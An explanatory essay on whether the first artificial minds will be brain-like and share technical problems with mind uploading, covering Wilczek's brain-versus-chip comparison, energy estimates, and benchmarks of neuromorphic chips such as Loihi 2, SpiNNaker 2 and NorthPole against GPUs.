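# Will the first artificial minds resemble brains, and does building them share its technical problems with mind uploading?

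## What the question asks, and the argument in steps

An artificial mind, loosely defined, is a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people do. Engineers might build one by writing and training programs without regard for biology, by borrowing some of the brain's methods, or by scanning a human brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer. If that model preserves a particular person's memories and character, the procedure is called mind uploading. The question is whether the first artificial minds will resemble brains, and whether their builders will face the same technical problems as people trying to upload a mind.

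### Neurons, transistors and networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it sends a brief pulse, or spike, down a longer fibre called the axon.

A synapse is the junction at which one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. The strength of this effect can change with experience. Neuroscientists call such changes plasticity, and brains learn through them.

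Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, stresses how much this simple picture leaves out: neurons also process information inside their dendrites and axons, and they influence one another through about 10 common neurotransmitters and some 200 rarer neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

A transistor is an electronic switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Chip designers combine billions of them into circuits that store numbers and do arithmetic.

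An artificial neural network is usually a program running on such a chip. Each of its units takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function h:

y = h(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training adjusts the network's weights, which act roughly like synapses, until its outputs are correct. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) place these networks at the simplified end of brain modelling, with both the neurons and their arrangement pared down. These networks can also work as learning systems in their own right.

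### Two meanings of strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its original meaning, the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Weak AI was the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Searle accepted weak AI. He rejected strong AI based on a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

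In forecasting, the same phrase often means a machine with general human-level ability, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but not consciousness. It proposes testing for AGI with the test batteries that psychologists use on people.

Papers use the terms "AGI" and "strong AI" inconsistently. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several differing definitions. One requires only that a machine be at least as intelligent as an average human, while another requires a strong AI to be conscious and free of all human control. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) instead uses "AGI" for broad ability and "strong AI" for machines that have real mental states.

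The difference matters here because Searle held that no program is enough for understanding, however well it performs. A brain emulation running on an ordinary computer is also a program, so his objection applies to it as much as to a chatbot. The argument about what engineers will copy concerns ability, so a person can accept or reject it without deciding whether Searle was right.

### Emulating a brain and uploading a person

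Emulation is a stricter standard than simulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom give the difference a mathematical form. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f determines how each of the brain's states leads to the next, and g determines the output. A machine with its own rules, F and G, simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation produces the brain's outputs through the same internal steps, at whatever level of detail its builders have chosen.

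A copy of a brain is unlikely to pass the strict test, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences between two systems grow large. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

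Emulating a human brain is also a different goal from mind uploading, which requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call an "individual" emulation. An individual emulation would be more like one original brain than like any other, and would keep most of that brain's memories and skills. Their "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without being a copy of anyone in particular.

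The most familiar proposal for mind uploading is destructive. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes freezing a brain, recording its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and loading the record into a computer model. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious. He is much less sure that it would be the same person, since a perfect twin of Chalmers would have the same brain organisation and still be somebody else. That doubt affects whether anyone should want to be uploaded, but it has hardly any bearing on the technical problems.

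### Three routes on one scale

Eth distinguishes three routes to a machine with general human-level ability.

- AI built from scratch, which he calls "de novo". Programmers devise whatever algorithms produce intelligence on a computer.
- Brain-like AI, which he calls "neuromorphic". Researchers study the brain and take over certain key features of its architecture.
- Brain emulation. Technicians scan the brain of a particular human, turn the scan into a model and run it.

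(The word "neuromorphic" also describes chips with circuits that imitate neurons. That is a fact about hardware, and a company could in principle use such a chip on any of the three routes.)

Eth ranked the routes by their similarity to a human brain. AI built from scratch is the least similar, followed by brain-like AI, the simulation of a generic human brain, and the emulation of a particular person. He made the scale to compare dangers, and he rated brain-like AI the least safe because it would be messier than a program designed from scratch and would lack the compassion that an emulated human might have.

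Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty (2024), in *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI*, draw the boundaries differently from Eth. They treat replicating a brain's whole physical structure and replicating selected aspects of it, such as spiking neurons or synaptic plasticity, as a single approach. If brain-like AI and emulation are one project, we would expect them to share problems, but if they are separate, as in Eth's division, someone has to show that they do.

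### Six levels of resemblance

A single scale is handy, but "resembles a brain" can mean at least six things.

| Level | What the machine has in common with a brain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The physical stuff | Living neurons in a dish, on a grid of electrodes |
| Cells | Parts that act like neurons | A circuit that emits a pulse when its voltage crosses a threshold |
| Wiring | Which parts connect to which | A model of a fly's brain that follows its connectome, the map of its neurons and synapses |
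| Learning rules | How connections change with experience | A rule that strengthens a connection when the sending unit fires just before the receiving one |
| Internal representations | What patterns of activity stand for | An image-recognition network with units that respond to edges at one angle, as some cells in the visual cortex do |
| Behaviour | Outputs for given inputs | A language model that writes like a particular diarist |

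A model can resemble a brain at one level without resembling it at others. The diary model behaves like its author, at least on familiar subjects, but its wiring is nothing like the author's. The image network picks out edges much as a visual cortex does, but its units need not spike. A model with a fly's exact wiring can still behave wrongly, because a wiring map alone does not specify many of the model's settings, including how strongly one neuron drives the next.

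Even researchers trying to model brains get uneven results. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten.

An emulation running on silicon is at the top of Eth's scale although it shares no material with a brain. Any machine with general human-level ability will match people in much of what it can do, however it works inside. The dispute is therefore mostly about the levels between material and ability, especially cells, wiring and learning rules, which are the mechanisms an engineer might copy.

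### The argument and the reply

The argument for brain-like first minds has four premises.

1. Brains have advantages over computer chips.
2. Engineers will want those advantages in their machines.
3. Copying the brain's mechanisms is the best way to get them.
4. Copying those mechanisms takes the same knowledge and tools as emulating a brain.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the first artificial minds will be brain-like. With premise 4, they also imply that building such minds involves the same hard problems as uploading a mind.

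The physicist Frank Wilczek provides material for the first half in *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019). He says brains have several advantages over current chips, chiefly in how their units connect and develop, and he expects consumers, armed forces and space programmes to keep demanding more intelligent machines. He does not assert premise 3 or premise 4.

In premise 3, "best" has to mean something close to "soonest". If copying the brain would eventually produce the finest machines but take fifty years longer than some other method, copying would be the best way in one sense, but the first artificial minds would still draw little on biology. The advantages in question also have to matter for general ability. A chip that could repair itself would be useful, but self-repair wouldn't make it more intelligent.

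Premise 4 depends on what kind of knowledge each project needs. Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulation requires a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but little understanding of what the parts are for. They give the example of coherent oscillations, rhythms of activity that may help a brain bind features into a single concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, an accurate model of the neurons will produce them whether or not anyone understands their purpose. But an engineer who wants to borrow only the useful part of a brain has to know which part that is. Eth therefore expects brain-like AI to require more conceptual understanding and emulation to require more detailed knowledge.

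The two kinds of knowledge overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulators need some understanding of function, both to decide which data to collect and to test the result. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how large the overlap is. Even a large overlap would cover only what it takes to emulate a brain in general, and an uploader must also capture whatever makes a brain a particular person's.

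The reply to the argument is that a machine can do what a brain does without processing information the way a brain does. Engineers can therefore pursue the brain's advantages with whatever methods suit computers, and they may succeed before anyone works out how the brain achieves them.

Someone who replies this way can accept premises 1 and 2 but disputes premise 3. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a builder who cares only about results needs the right outputs O, and F can be anything. This standard, functional reproduction, is looser than some related ideas in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains functionalism as the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role. Functionalists therefore still care about what happens between input and output, as does Chalmers,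 whose ideal upload has a computational counterpart for every neuron. Functional reproduction requires neither the same causal roles nor a counterpart for every neuron.

Premise 4 also comes under attack, though less directly. Copying the brain may take the same knowledge as emulating it, but if engineers never copy the brain, this does not apply to the machines they build. Eth adds that even engineers who do copy the brain may be able to replace a part they do not understand with a different algorithm that does the same general job, which someone trying to emulate that part cannot do.

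## Frank Wilczek's comparison of brains and computer chips

The first premise of the argument is that brains have advantages over computer chips. Wilczek, who received a Nobel Prize in physics in 2004, compared the two as pieces of engineering in his 2019 talk. He made much the same comparison in "The Unity of Intelligence", an essay in the collection *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019). *Deep Thinking* (Epstein Exposed, 2025) reproduces the book's manuscript under its working title, and the printed wording may differ in places.

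Wilczek's two lists, combined from the talk and the essay, look like this. (The rows are not pairs.)

| Advantages of chips | Advantages of brains |
|---|---|
| Speed | Compactness, from using all three dimensions |
| Very small parts | Self-repair |
| Digital memory, which allows exact copying and error correction | Senses and muscles that work smoothly with the rest |
| A known, modular design that accepts new programs and sensors | Thousands of connections per unit, against about a hundred on a chip |
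| No fatigue and no death | Units that grow, reproduce and adjust to experience |
| Readiness for quantum components | |

Having small parts is a different advantage from being compact. Wilczek notes in the essay that a neuron is about 10 microns across, while electronic parts are approaching the size of molecules, which are about 10,000 times smaller. The brain's parts are bulky, but it packs them well.

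Wilczek's thesis, which Brockman prints in the table of contents, is that AI's advantages "appear permanent" while the brain's "appear transient".

### Checking the speed claim

In the talk, Wilczek puts transistors at 10 billion operations per second. He sets this against the rate at which people can still tell that a film is a series of stills, about 40 images per second, and says the difference is "a factor of a billion there, at least, plus an order of magnitude". The division gives a smaller number:

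10,000,000,000 ÷ 40 = 250,000,000

His factor of a billion is therefore four times too high, and forty times too high if we add the order of magnitude.

The bigger problem with Wilczek's ratio is that it compares a single transistor with a whole act of perception, since noticing flicker takes a great many neurons in the eye and several regions of the brain. Comparing a transistor with a neuron would be fairer, but neurons fire at widely varying rates. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an average of 0.7 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second in bursts, well above the limit of "a few 10s per second" that Wilczek gives in the essay. His figure of 10 billion cycles per second for chips is also generous, since ordinary processors run at nearer 3 billion.

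| What the chip is compared with | Events per second | Chip at 10 billion per second | Chip at 3 billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average neuron | 0.7 | 14 billion times faster | 4 billion times faster |
| Noticing film frames | 40 | 250 million times faster | 75 million times faster |
| Fast neuron in a burst | 500 | 20 million times faster | 6 million times faster |

The bottom row is the better guide to speed of response, and it puts the chip at most tens of millions of times ahead. The average firing rate makes the brain look slowest because it measures how often a neuron fires rather than how quickly it can respond.

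Even so, a chip would not necessarily think millions of times faster, because a brain's neurons all work at once. With 500 trillion synapses and 0.7 spikes per second, the brain produces about 350 trillion synaptic events per second, 35,000 times as many events as Wilczek's single transistor. (Olin-Ammentorp's paper gives 500 billion synapses, but its efficiency figure for the brain is only correct with 500 trillion.) A chip also works in parallel, since it has billions of transistors. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) contrasted the brain's many noisy units, all firing together, with the fast serial operation of most computers, but added that the distinction was blurring.

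### The brain's five advantages, in 2019 and now

Wilczek expected ordinary engineering to supply three of the brain's five advantages: compactness, senses and muscles, and, with a little less confidence, self-repair.

Compactness matters because it shortens the distance that signals travel. A million units laid flat fill a square 1,000 units on a side, but stacked they fill a cube only 100 units on a side. Chip makers etch circuits onto flat silicon, and in 2019 a processor was still essentially one layer of transistors under several layers of wiring. But the best AI processors already sat beside stacks of memory chips, with vertical connections running through each stack. As of 2026, the stacks are taller and faster, and some manufacturers bond memory directly on top of a processor. Heat limits this stacking because a processor that draws hundreds of watts is hard to cool under other layers,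 while the brain produces so little heat that blood can carry it away.

Self-repair in a brain means that surviving tissue can sometimes take over the work of damaged tissue. Chips could not regrow a broken transistor in 2019 and still cannot, so engineers use redundancy to keep systems working. They build in spare memory rows and cores so that the factory can switch off faulty ones, and they store extra bits that let the memory detect and correct errors. During a long training run, they also save the model's state at intervals so that the run can resume after a machine fails. These methods all existed in 2019, but they matter more in 2026, when the largest training runs use so many processors that failures are routine.

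Evolution fitted the senses and muscles to the brain over many millions of years, but the senses are not especially good by the standards of physics. Wilczek points out that human eyes sample a small part of the spectrum, take "three crude averages" of it to see colour, and miss polarisation altogether. Cameras could already do better in 2019. He says the bottleneck was getting information in and out of such devices quickly, in a form the processor could use. Language models have since begun to handle images, audio and video, which removes part of that bottleneck, but robots still have much more trouble than animals with unfamiliar physical surroundings.

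The other two advantages, connectivity and development, were the ones Wilczek thought far beyond existing engineering.

The brain has far more physical connections per unit than a chip, but Wilczek's numbers for both vary. In the talk, he gives the brain thousands of connections per unit and chips "maybe a hundred". In the manuscript that Epstein Exposed reproduces, the figures are several hundred and "only a handful". *Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain* (Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues, 2024) gives about 8,000 synapses per neuron, which is closer to the talk's figure for the brain.

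But a chip's speed can make up for its shortage of wires. An artificial neural network's connections are numbers in memory, which the chip fetches and multiplies in batches, so it doesn't need a wire for each one. One circuit that does a billion multiplications per second can process all the inputs of a unit with 8,000 of them in 8 microseconds. A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, so the circuit could process 125 such units, one after another, in that time.

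This trick requires every number to travel from memory to the processor, which takes time and energy. This is the main reason AI chip makers have put so much work into stacked memory and fast links between chips. In 2019 engineers could link a small group of processors closely enough for them to work almost as one. By 2026 a single rack links dozens, but each transistor still has about as few connections as before.

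Of the brain's advantages, development is the one chips are furthest from matching. A brain makes its own cells by division, so their number grows exponentially. The new neurons move into place and form far more connections than the adult brain will keep, and experience then strengthens some and removes others. Wilczek thought self-reproducing machines might become a great new field of research, but chip makers have not taken it up and still manufacture every processor in a factory.

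It is unclear whether this has held AI back. Cell division produces a huge number of units without assembling them one by one, and a chip factory does the same by printing billions of transistors at a time. The other half of development, sculpting by experience, is similar to training an artificial neural network, though training leaves the chip itself unchanged. Wilczek knew this and called it a powerful method, but thought real neural networks were "on another scale altogether". The owner of a trained network can also copy everything it has learned onto another machine, which no one can do with a brain.

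### Energy

Wilczek leaves out the brain advantage that people cite most often, which is its low power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years that comes to

20 watts × 8,766 hours per year × 20 years ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours, or 3.5 MWh.

For comparison, Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a leading language model in 2025 took about 10²⁵ operations. A good AI processor at full load performs roughly a trillion operations per joule. At that rate, training takes 10¹³ joules, or about 2.8 GWh, which would power 800 brains for 20 years. The real figure is probably several times higher, because cooling also uses power and processors spend part of a training run waiting for data.

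Yoo and colleagues give a much higher estimate, writing that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took more than 12 million dollars' worth of energy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 million dollars buys 120 GWh, enough to run 34,000 brains for 20 years. This estimate is very unlikely to be right, because GPT-3 needed only about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the number for the 2025 model. The 12 million dollars may have been the price of renting the computers, with electricity as a small part of it.

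Even with a good figure for training energy, the comparison would leave out a lot. A language model starts from random numbers, but a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the energy used in that process isn't counted. A person also needs a body, which uses several times as much power as the brain. For the machine, the comparison omits the energy used in failed experiments, in making the chips, and over the lifetimes of everyone who wrote the training text.

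The most important omission is that a trained model can be copied. Developers can train it once and run it on many machines, whereas each new person takes another 20 years to develop. At the estimated 2.8 GWh, the training energy per copy is below a person's 3.5 MWh if there are more than 800 copies.

Running the copies also takes energy, and Olin-Ammentorp found no clear advantage for the brain here. People talk at 100 to 300 words per minute, and language models divide text into tokens, at about two tokens per word. A 20-watt brain therefore uses between 2 and 6 joules per token. Language models on an Nvidia A10, a fairly modest processor, can use a similar amount or less. However, the comparison favors the models because it includes any that score at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is very weak by current standards. It also favors them because the brain's figure includes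 the energy it uses for other tasks during speech, such as keeping the person upright and watching the room.

The brain uses less energy per operation than most AI chips. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that it performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and some chips perform several orders of magnitude fewer. The gap is shrinking as chip designers switch to less precise numbers, which take less energy to multiply.

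Neither measure includes the work of deciding what to think about. In Olin-Ammentorp's example, a driver turns a corner and notices an odd rumble from the front right wheel. A language model may well explain the rumble, but only after the driver has picked it out from the traffic, the weather and the car's usual noises, and typed a question. Some of the model's apparent efficiency comes from people having already done this filtering.

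### Testing the forecast

Wilczek thought AI would take "decades, if not centuries" to outstrip human intelligence, because "the engineering substrate just isn't there". In the essay, he guessed that engineering would need many decades, but few centuries, to match the brain's advantages.

Developments since 2019 fit badly with the reason Wilczek gave for his forecast, though seven years is too short a time to refute a forecast about decades. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. The AI found the main logical step, and leading mathematicians checked it. Language models have solved many other decades-old problems in recent months. Very few people can do this kind of work, and the models do it on factory-made digital chips that lack the dense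 wiring and capacity for growth that Wilczek thought so important.

But some newer language models did worse than older ones on a test built by Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues, which measures how well a model can abstract the key features of data and predict what comes next. Poor scores on this test show that progress is uneven, but not that the models are below human level, because Zenil's standard is a flawless predictor, which no human could match either.

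Some people in the industry go much further than either result would justify. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer announced that "superintelligence is arriving". He was apparently responding to an Anthropic mathematician who believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's chatbot. Nobody had verified the proof. The executive's announcement isn't a measurement, so it doesn't show that Wilczek's forecast was wrong.

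Since 2019, companies have mostly built more and better hardware of the existing kind, not the kind Wilczek said was missing. This weakens a defense his supporters might offer, that the hardware really was missing in 2019 and AI improved because companies then built it. The defense has some support, since the number of operations used to train leading language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Wilczek himself gave Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, at least as much credit for AI's progress as clever algorithms.

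His caution looks better justified for machines that must act in the physical world. He gave housekeeping robots and mechanical soldiers as examples of products with a ready market. In 2025, Olin-Ammentorp still described AI as thriving only in controlled settings, where people supply its power and information.

### Does an advantage have to be copied?

Even if Wilczek was right about every item on his list, premise 3 would not follow. Redundancy already provides much of the benefit of self-repair, and low power use may not matter much for intelligence. Some engineers imitate the spikes of neurons in the hope of saving energy, but using more electricity raises a machine's running costs without making it less intelligent, and AI companies have been willing to pay those costs.

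Yoo and colleagues make a very strong case for copying the brain. They want hardware that is "brain-derived" and not merely "brain-inspired". They argue that silicon cannot faithfully reproduce the changes that ions and molecules cause inside a neuron, and that electrical wiring cannot give each of several billion artificial neurons its 8,000 connections. They propose learning rules like those of the cortex and new materials, including artificial synapses that work by moving ions in and out of a thin film. The result might be a prototype "artificial brain" with a general ability to learn.

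Their point about silicon is a serious one for anyone trying to build a physical replica of a neuron. It matters for building intelligence only if intelligence depends on those particular changes, and the success of language models on ordinary chips suggests that much of it does not.

The engineers' own design for connectivity is not very biological. They would use light for the long-distance connections because many signals at different wavelengths can share one path, and brains have nothing like this. Their artificial synapses can switch in 20 nanoseconds, about 50,000 times faster than a one-millisecond spike. So even engineers who set out to derive a machine from the brain take one property from it, dense connection, and produce it by other means.

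They would rely more on neuroscience for learning. The first gap they list in earlier work is not understanding how networks of neurons learn and change. People trying to emulate a brain also need to know how its synapses change, so on this route the two projects would share at least one hard problem, as premise 4 says.

Olin-Ammentorp argues more narrowly that AI needs further ideas from biology to cope with real-world surroundings and adapt to unusual tasks. That may be true, but we can't infer much from it about the *first* artificial minds, which could appear in data centres well before anyone builds a capable robot.

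The history of AI also suggests that building an artificial mind doesn't require copying the brain. Mounk, in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, observes that if AI researchers had waited to understand the brain, they would still know too little to build anything as smart as ChatGPT 3.5. As Wilczek notes, they did borrow the general idea of a neural network from biology. That idea was very valuable, but borrowing it didn't require much knowledge of how brains work.

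Wilczek comes closest to premise 3 when he says in the essay that biology "might point the way" to machines that grow and organise themselves. But he also expects the most powerful minds will eventually be "quite different things from human brains as we know them today".

After the talk, Brockman raised the idea of copying a whole brain. Wilczek replied that engineers could in principle replicate a brain's function, since mind comes from matter, but that this was a thought experiment and "not practical at all". Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, objected that laboratories were already slicing up mouse brains and imaging every synapse. Wilczek answered that this was still very far from having a working brain, or even a working piece of one.

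## Chips that imitate neurons

Engineers have been building chips with neuron-like circuits since the 1980s, mostly in the hope of matching the brain's low power use. As premise 3 predicts, they copied the brain's mechanisms to get one of its advantages. But the best-known chips have tended to copy less of the neuron over time, and none of them has been used to train a leading AI model.

### What the designers copied

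Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at Caltech, started the field and named it "neuromorphic". A transistor that is almost switched off lets through a small current, which grows exponentially with the voltage at the control terminal. The channels in a neuron's membrane respond to voltage in a similar way. Mead realised that a few transistors could therefore imitate a patch of membrane through their own physics rather than by calculation. He and his student Misha Mahowald built a silicon retina whose analogue circuits responded to changes in light roughly as cells in the eye do, copying the cells' electrical behaviour but not their chemistry.

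*Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) notes that changes in voltage and temperature disturb the signals in analogue circuits and make them less accurate. Most of the large chips that followed were digital.

IBM's TrueNorth chip (2014) used spikes, as neurons do, and put memory beside the circuits that use it. It held a million artificial neurons but could not learn by changing its synapses while it ran. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* that fitting so many neurons onto the chip effectively limited each one to 256 inputs, whereas a neuron in the brain has thousands.

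IBM's next chip, NorthPole (2023), kept the local memory but dropped the spikes. It runs ordinary artificial neural networks, which must first be trained on other hardware. Maginative's *IBM Unveils NorthPole, A Breakthrough AI Chip Architecture Enabling Massive Efficiency Gains* reports IBM's claim that the chip is about 4,000 times faster than TrueNorth. Nine years of manufacturing progress explain part of that speedup, but dropping the spikes clearly did no harm.

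Intel's Loihi 2 (2021) is closer to biology. Intel lists spikes, combined memory and computing, and continuously changing connections among the principles it borrowed. But each Loihi 2 neuron is a small program that users can rewrite, and its spikes can carry numbers, unlike a real neuron's.

Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, contains 1,152 of these chips. It has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Data Center Dynamics reports that Intel considers it roughly equivalent to an owl's brain, but the comparison is only about the number of neurons. Hala Point has about 111 synapses per neuron, compared with about 8,000 in a human brain. At full power it uses about 2.3 microwatts per neuron, around 10,000 times as much as a human brain, although its neurons can run faster than biological ones.

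Engineers in Dresden and Manchester developed SpiNNaker 2, which runs neurons as software and has no neuron circuits. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes its 152 small general-purpose processors. The designers copied the brain's pattern of communication, in which one cell sends the same brief signal to many others. They also added circuits for multiplying matrices, which ordinary neural networks need and brains do not have.

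All these engineers copied only a few features of the brain. Those features, spikes and local memory, were textbook neuroscience long before the chips existed. Designing the chips therefore took little of the detailed knowledge about synapses that an emulation requires, which weakens premise 4.

### How an event-driven chip saves energy

A conventional AI chip usually multiplies every input by every weight, including inputs that are zero. An event-driven chip works only when a neuron spikes:

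1. A neuron spikes and its voltage resets.
2. The chip sends a short message, containing little more than the neuron's identity, to the cores that hold the neurons it connects to.
3. Each of those cores looks up the relevant weights in its own memory and adds them to the voltages of the receiving neurons.
4. If this pushes any of them over the threshold, they spike in turn.

A silent neuron sends no message, so no core looks up its weights.

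Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, each connected to all 1,000, and 2% of them spike at each step. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) gives typical energy figures for an older generation of chips, which use 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. The event-driven chip only has to add, because a spike is either absent or counts as one, and multiplying by one changes nothing.

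| | Chip that updates everything | Event-driven chip |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that cause work | 1,000 | 20 |
| Connections processed | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Energy per connection | 4.6 picojoules | 0.9 picojoules |
| Energy per step | 4.6 microjoules | 0.018 microjoules |

The event-driven chip does a fiftieth of the operations and uses about 1/256 of the energy. Local memory also saves energy, because fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

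In practice the advantage is much smaller. A spiking network often needs several steps to process an input that a conventional network handles in one pass. With ten steps, the ratio falls from 256 to about 26. Voltages also leak between spikes, so most chips still update all 1,000 neurons at each step.

A chip also uses power when it is idle. SpiNNaker 2 idles at just under 250 milliwatts, which is very good for a chip of its size. Over a one-millisecond step, that is still nearly 250 microjoules, or about 14,000 times the energy of the spikes in the example. The chip can hold more than 150,000 neurons, and it has to be fairly full before the savings on spikes matter.

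Researchers often publish calculations like the one in the table. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* estimates that a network that reconstructs images from the spikes of retinal cells uses about 70 times less energy, because it performs 13.6 times fewer operations and each uses 5.1 times less energy. Nobody measured that energy on a chip. *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026) states that its own estimate ignores moving data, control circuits and the energy needed to produce spikes. *Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out leakage, the current that flows whether or not anything spikes. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) calls it "imprudent" to compare the two kinds of network on arithmetic alone.

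### Comparisons with graphics processors

Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide the most informative comparison between GPUs and a chip that imitates neurons, in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a language model with 370 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its weights take only three values, one of them zero, so additions can replace multiplications.

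They compared Loihi 2 with two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 for data centres and the Jetson Orin Nano for small devices. The other models in the table are transformers, the usual design for language models. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Hardware and model | Writing (millijoules per token) | Reading (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model, 370 million parameters | 405 | 3.7 |
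| H100, same model before adaptation | 9,800 to 10,100 | 0.9 to 6.1 |
| H100, transformer, 370 million | 5,500 to 8,200 | 3.8 to 11.3 |
| Jetson, Llama-style transformer, 400 million | 719 to 1,200 | 6.8 to 11.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen transformer, 500 million | 785 to 1,200 | 4.4 to 17.9 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 uses at most about half as much energy as the Jetson, and a twenty-fourth as much as an H100 running the same model. The H100 comparison favours Loihi 2 because the researchers gave each chip one request at a time, which leaves most of an H100 idle, while a data centre would serve many users at once. When reading text, the H100 can process many tokens together, and it uses a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 on a 16,000-token text.

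The Loihi 2 figures are also preliminary estimates. The researchers put one block of the model on a single chip and checked that it behaved like their simulation. Two of the four authors worked at Intel.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The model averages 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests on which guessing would get about 33%. A transformer of the same size gets 41.1%, and Qwen gets 51.1%. So the Jetson used twice the energy per token but ran a much more accurate model. Abreu and colleagues expect that training their model the way Qwen was trained would close most of this gap. That is plausible, but they had not tried it.

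Other results are harder to interpret. *All On-Board* (2026) describes a Loihi 2 chip that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with both the learning and the simulated cart running on the chip. A data-centre GPU used about 1,000 times as much energy on the same kind of task and took about ten times as long. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the GPU ran different software and the problem was too small to use it fully.

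Which chip comes out ahead can depend on what is measured. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker 2 performed each step of a simulation 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or GPU, though the GPU code was not optimised. But exchanging data with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the ordinary machines.

A neuromorphic chip may not be the most efficient way to run a spiking network. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* describes a general-purpose processor with a few extra instructions for data that is mostly zeros. On an image-recognition network, this processor was up to 4.4 times as energy-efficient as LSMCore, a leading neuromorphic processor, with 8-bit arithmetic, and 2.2 times as efficient with 16-bit arithmetic.

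The largest reported gains in energy efficiency come from the chips' makers. Modha (2024) reports in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* that IBM's chip was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a recent GPU on a language model with 3 billion parameters. This applies when each user needs a very fast response, the condition under which GPUs waste the most energy. The chip doesn't use spikes, so the result is evidence for local memory but not for imitating neurons. *A Scalable NorthPole System* (2025) describes a larger system that IBM has since built, a 30-kilowatt rack of 288 cards. It runs a model with 8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

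In July 2026 a team at Peking University claimed that its chip, which stores and processes data in the same array, could model brain structures up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 (reported in Chik 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*). The claim is about speed, not energy use, and the A100 dates from 2020.

### Why GPUs still train the leading models

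Training suits GPUs very well because developers feed a network large batches of examples, and a GPU can fetch each weight once for the whole batch. If the 1,000-neuron network processes 500 examples together, the GPU uses each fetched weight in 500 multiplications. An event-driven chip can't share fetches so easily, because each example makes a different set of 20 neurons spike.

Spiking networks are also hard to train. The standard method calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. But a slight change usually leaves the spikes unchanged and occasionally adds or removes one, so the slope the method needs is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. Researchers therefore replace the threshold with a smooth curve during training. This works fairly well, but the computer has to store the state of every neuron at every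 time step, which takes a lot of memory.

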